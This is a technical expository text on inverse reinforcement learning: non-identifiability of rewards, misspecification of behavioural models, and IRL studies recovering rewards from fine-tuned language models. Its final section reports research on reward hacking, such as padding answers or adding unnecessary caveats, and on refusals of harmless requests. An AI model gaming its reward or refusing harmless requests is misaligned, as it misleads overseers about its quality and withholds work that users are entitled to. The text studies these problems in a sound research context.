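Every method so far has assumed a behavioural model, meaning a model of how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. Nobody knows the right model for a person. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy the suspense, misjudge the odds or act out of habit, and the purchases look the same in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behaviour can reveal about a reward when the behavioural model is also unknown.

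### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

A person can be described by a planner p and a reward R. The planner is a function that takes any reward and returns a policy, so it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π and the dynamics exactly and has to find the pair.

Any reward fits any policy. To prove this, one only has to choose the planner that returns π whatever the reward is. In the three-state world, all of these pairs fit a person who always goes to A:

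| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| chooses the best plan | 1 for A, 0.5 for B, 0 for C | the person likes A best |
| chooses the worst plan | −1 for A, −0.5 for B, 0 for C | the person likes A least and always gets it wrong |
| always goes to A | 0 everywhere | the person has a habit and no preferences |
| takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for going to A, 0 otherwise | the person likes doing whatever they do |

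The second row follows from a general rule. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward as p would its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so whenever (p, R) fits, (−p, −R) also fits.

Watching the person in more environments can't distinguish the two pairs, because they predict the same behaviour everywhere. If A disappears, the person goes to B, which is the best plan under R and the worst under −R. But an assistant that adopted −R as the person's reward would go to C.

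An agent that can't tell R from −R can't find a policy that is safe under both. For any policy, the regret under R and the regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so one of them is at least half the gap. In the three-state world, no policy can guarantee a regret below 5. Armstrong and Mindermann take a more general version of this result from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards.

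### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For any pair that fits, a short addition to this program computes the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. A few more instructions turn the policy into the habit pair, or into the pair that rewards the person for doing whatever they do, so these degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. The pair (−p, −R) is also about as complex as (p, R), since it only adds two minus signs.

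The argument depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the right pair is a single symbol. In ordinary languages the differences in length should be small, but under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a ten-bit difference makes one pair about 1,000 times as probable as the other. However, there is no reason to expect the right pair to be the shorter one.

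Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, although the problem with −R doesn't depend on this. Human biases are intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and changing the order of questions can alter what they report about their own values. This makes the conjecture plausible, but the policy already contains the effects of the biases, and nobody has measured how much information is added by splitting it into a planner and a reward.

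### Assumptions and other evidence

People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. An algorithm that infers preferences also needs normative assumptions.

One approach is to write known biases into the planner. Skalse and Abate review several attempts. Evans and colleagues (2016) modelled people who discount the future hyperbolically, which can make them put off what they had planned to do. Singh and colleagues (2018) allowed for different attitudes to risk. Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many models from psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model improves. Models like these assume that the person is trying to get the reward, however badly, so they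 exclude the anti-rational planner.

Another approach is to learn the planner from data, which is possible if the observer already knows the person's reward in some tasks. For example, if we know that someone wants to win at chess, we can learn how they plan from their losing moves. We then have to assume that they plan the same way in other tasks. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties.

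We could also ask people what they want. Ibarz and colleagues (2018), for example, combined demonstrations with people's comparisons of video clips in Atari games. Answering a question is also behaviour, and an anti-rational person with reward −R would give the same answers as a rational person with reward R. But we can reject −R by assuming that people mostly mean what they say, which is a much weaker assumption than a complete formula for their mistakes.

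### How wrong the behavioural model can be

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless when the assumed planner is roughly right. In their setting, the observer assumes one behavioural model and the data come from another. An error is harmless if every reward the observer could infer is equivalent to the true one.

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates a wrong inverse temperature β, as the second section explained, but no other error if the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to have the right optimal policies, the model works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose a person with the true reward in the three-state world goes to A 60 per cent of the time, to B 15 per cent and to C 25 per cent. An observer who assumes β = 1 correctly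 infers that A is best, but wrongly infers that C is worth 0.51 more than B. If A then disappears, an agent with this reward goes to C. The optimality model doesn't tolerate any error, even when only the optimal policies matter.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the error in the reward with a STARC distance and found that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward. The 2022 paper had assumed that it did, and had treated two rewards as either equivalent or not.

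Suppose a person can go straight home or stop at a shop on the way. The person's discount factor is 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. For any x, the observer can't rule out potential shaping that adds 0.91x for entering the shop and subtracts x for leaving it. At the person's real discount factor, this shaping makes the detour worth 0.01x more. If x is 1,000, the detour is worth 10 more, which could easily reverse the choice.

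Two almost opposite rewards can both fit the behaviour if the observer has the discount factor even slightly wrong, and no answer can be close to both. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer therefore can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, which is how far the swapped reward is from the true one in the three-state world. The only condition is that actions affect where the person goes. The same is true of any error in the assumed dynamics, because of S'-redistribution. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an error of only 0.01 would be a good result.

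Like the theorems about transfer, these results describe worst cases. If x is at most 1, the value of the detour is wrong by at most 0.01. That error hardly matters if the two routes differ in value by 1, but it matters if they differ by 0.005. A limit on the size of rewards is therefore enough only if we also know roughly how much the person's options differ in value.

Errors in the observed policy can have a similar effect. If we multiply the true reward in the three-state world by 0.01, a noisy expert with β = 1 goes to A, B and C 33.5, 33.3 and 33.2 per cent of the time. Reversing the reward swaps the first and last figures, so a tiny sampling error could lead an observer to infer the opposite reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any continuous behavioural model. But with the original reward, the expert goes to A far more often than to C, so only a large error could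 reverse the two.

### What a KL penalty reveals

With a language model, we know much more about the planner, because developers wrote the training procedure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's judgements of responses and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. A penalty keeps the trained model π close to the model π₀ that it started from. For a prompt x and a response y, training maximises

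Σ_y π(y|x) R(x,y) − α Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

The second sum is the KL divergence of π from π₀. If π₀ gave every response the same probability, the penalty would amount to the entropy bonus from the first section.

To find the best π, differentiate with respect to π(y|x), using a multiplier λ(x) to make the probabilities add up to 1:

R(x,y) − α log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] − α − λ(x) = 0.

This gives

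π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/α) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

R(x,y) = α log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + α log Z(x).

An observer with both models can compute the first term but not the second. Adding any function f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/α), so the factor cancels and π stays the same. Conversely, if two rewards lead to the same π, their first terms are equal, so the rewards can differ only by a function of the prompt.

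Suppose π₀ answers a prompt politely half the time and rudely half the time, and the trained model is polite 88 per cent of the time. With α = 1, the reward for a polite answer is higher than the reward for a rude one by log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The rewards could be 2 and 0, or 102 and 100.

Adding a function f(x) of the prompt to the reward doesn't change the ranking of responses to one prompt, but it does affect comparisons of scores across prompts, such as applying a single toxicity threshold to all of them. This ambiguity is another form of potential shaping, with f(x) in place of −Φ(x). If the reward must depend only on the response, and the same responses can follow different prompts, then f has to be constant. But many tasks don't allow this restriction, since "yes" is a good answer only to some questions.

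The derivation also assumes that training reached the optimum. If training stopped early, the ratio of the two models reflects the training algorithm as well as the reward.

### Toxicity rewards from small models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to two small open models, versions of Pythia with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained each model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. They then fitted a new reward to score non-toxic text above toxic text, with a double penalty for pairs in the wrong order. To fit this reward, they trained only a single linear layer on top of the original model.

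On 500 held-out sentences, the recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Both did slightly better than the known reward. The test measures agreement with human labels, so it can't show a match with the known reward, a perfect copy of which would have scored lower. The researchers had also sorted the training sentences by toxicity, and the recovered reward could have learned much of the distinction from this sorting, without any evidence from the trained model's behaviour.

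They also retrained the original models with the recovered rewards, which tests whether the outputs match. These are the estimated probabilities of toxic output on a standard set of prompts:

| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Known reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked as well as the known one. The figures for the larger model are uninformative because even the known reward hardly reduced its toxicity. The only direct comparison with a known reward came from a toy task using sentences that ended in a toxic or non-toxic adjective. The rank correlation between the two rewards (Kendall's tau) was 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1.

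Joselowitz and colleagues kept the reward from each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the rewards for the smaller model classified sentences about equally well but assigned them quite different values. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because users can choose the reward that suits them. But a penalty of 5 for toxic text and a bonus of 5 for non-toxic text differ only by a constant, so some of the variety may not affect behaviour.

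They also suggest that the double penalty addresses non-identifiability, but this doesn't follow. The penalty is a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, like the maximum margin rule in the third section, and adds no evidence about which reward is right.

### Learning from the hardest pairs

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, a follow-up from the same group, focused on the pairs of responses that are hardest for a recovered reward to rank. They trained four small models to be less toxic, again with a known reward. For each, they collected 20,000 pairs of one response from the original model and one from the trained model, and treated the trained model's response as preferred. Their algorithm, failure-aware IRL, counts a pair as a failure if the current reward ranks it wrongly or scores the two responses almost equally. It then requires a wider gap between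 the pair's scores or gives the pair more weight. It can find failures from the reward's own scores or with the help of toxicity labels.

These are the results for the larger Pythia model. F1 measures how well the reward classifies responses, with 1 as a perfect score. The distance is a version of STARC that removes only the mean and the scale:

| Method | F1 | Distance from the known reward |
|---|---|---|
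| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| with failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| with failures from scores | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| with failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| with failures from scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version that finds failures from scores produced the best classifiers but the rewards furthest from the known one. Patel and colleagues write that this version has the lowest distance, but in their table it has the highest. The versions that got closer to the known reward used toxicity labels, which are extra evidence about that reward.

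Retraining another of the models with a failure-aware reward left about 6 per cent of its outputs toxic, compared with 9 per cent with a reward from standard IRL and 4 per cent with the known reward.

Patel and colleagues also claim to prove that failures reduce the ambiguity of the reward. Their reward is a weighted sum θ·h(y) of features of the response. For a pair of responses whose features differ by d, standard maximum margin requires θ·d ≥ M, and their method replaces M with a larger M_fail for failures. Fewer values of θ meet this stricter requirement. But if θ meets all the original requirements, then θ multiplied by M_fail/M meets all the new ones and ranks every response the same way. The stricter margins exclude rewards only for being too small, so they don't reduce the ambiguity about how to rank responses.

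Their proof for maximum entropy has a similar flaw. It shows that the extra weight on failures raises the loss, so fewer rewards keep the loss below any fixed threshold. Doubling the loss on every pair would have the same effect without adding information.

The paper concludes that the distance from the known reward can't increase, yet in the table it rises from 0.686 to 0.850 and from 0.709 to 0.822. This may be because the method pushes apart the scores of some pairs that are also close under the known reward.

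### Contrasting a model with its starting point

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used the KL formula directly. For each prompt, their contrastive IRL takes one response from the trained model and four from the starting model, and trains a reward network to pick out the first. If the candidates are y₀ to y₄, the correct probability that yᵢ came from the trained model is

exp(R(x,yᵢ)/α) / Σ_j exp(R(x,y_j)/α).

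Z(x) and the probabilities under π₀ cancel because they do not depend on which candidate is right, so the method needs only samples from the two models.

Beigi and colleagues prove that this contrast identifies the reward up to a function of the prompt. The result follows from their assumptions, which include exact optimisation of the KL objective. But this is the same ambiguity as before, so the contrast doesn't make the reward any more identifiable. The reward's scale is also unknown unless the observer knows α.

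They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, which they trained separately with each of five known reward models. The recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known ones and agreed with them on 84 to 88 per cent of comparisons between responses. This is the best evidence in the three studies that a recovered reward matches a known one. More data and a larger network didn't raise the correlation much above 0.89, so incomplete optimisation may account for part of the remaining difference. The prompt term can also lower any correlation that mixes responses to different prompts.

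The researchers then trained the starting model again with the recovered reward and compared the result with the target, the model that they had trained with the known reward. They also tried imitation learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model:

| Model | KL divergence from the target | Known reward earned | Win rate against the target |
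|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation learning | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Contrastive IRL | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Target | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

Retraining reduced the KL divergence from 0.046 to 0.024, closing only about half the distance to the target. The known reward is more informative here, and on that measure the retrained model recovered 94 per cent of the improvement. DPO came closer to the target on every measure. As with GAIL, someone who only wants the target's behaviour doesn't need to recover a reward.

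The retraining used the same starting model and training settings as the original run. A weaker KL penalty would be a harder test because it would let the new model move towards responses that both original models rarely produced. The reward network was trained on few such responses, so its scores for them could be badly wrong.

Beigi and colleagues wanted a separate reward that they could inspect for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score through a shortcut such as padding its answers. They broke the recovered reward into thousands of simpler features and looked for those that contributed unusually heavily to known examples of hacking. For a model biased towards long answers, they found 22 features, including ones for repetition and unnecessary caveats. In another test, penalising the features they found cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent.

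A feature that depends only on the prompt adds the same amount to the score of every response to that prompt, so the models' behaviour doesn't determine its weight. If the examples of reward hacking come from unusual prompts, such a feature could look responsible for the hacking even though it has no effect on the responses. The method also needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so it's less useful for kinds that nobody has noticed yet.
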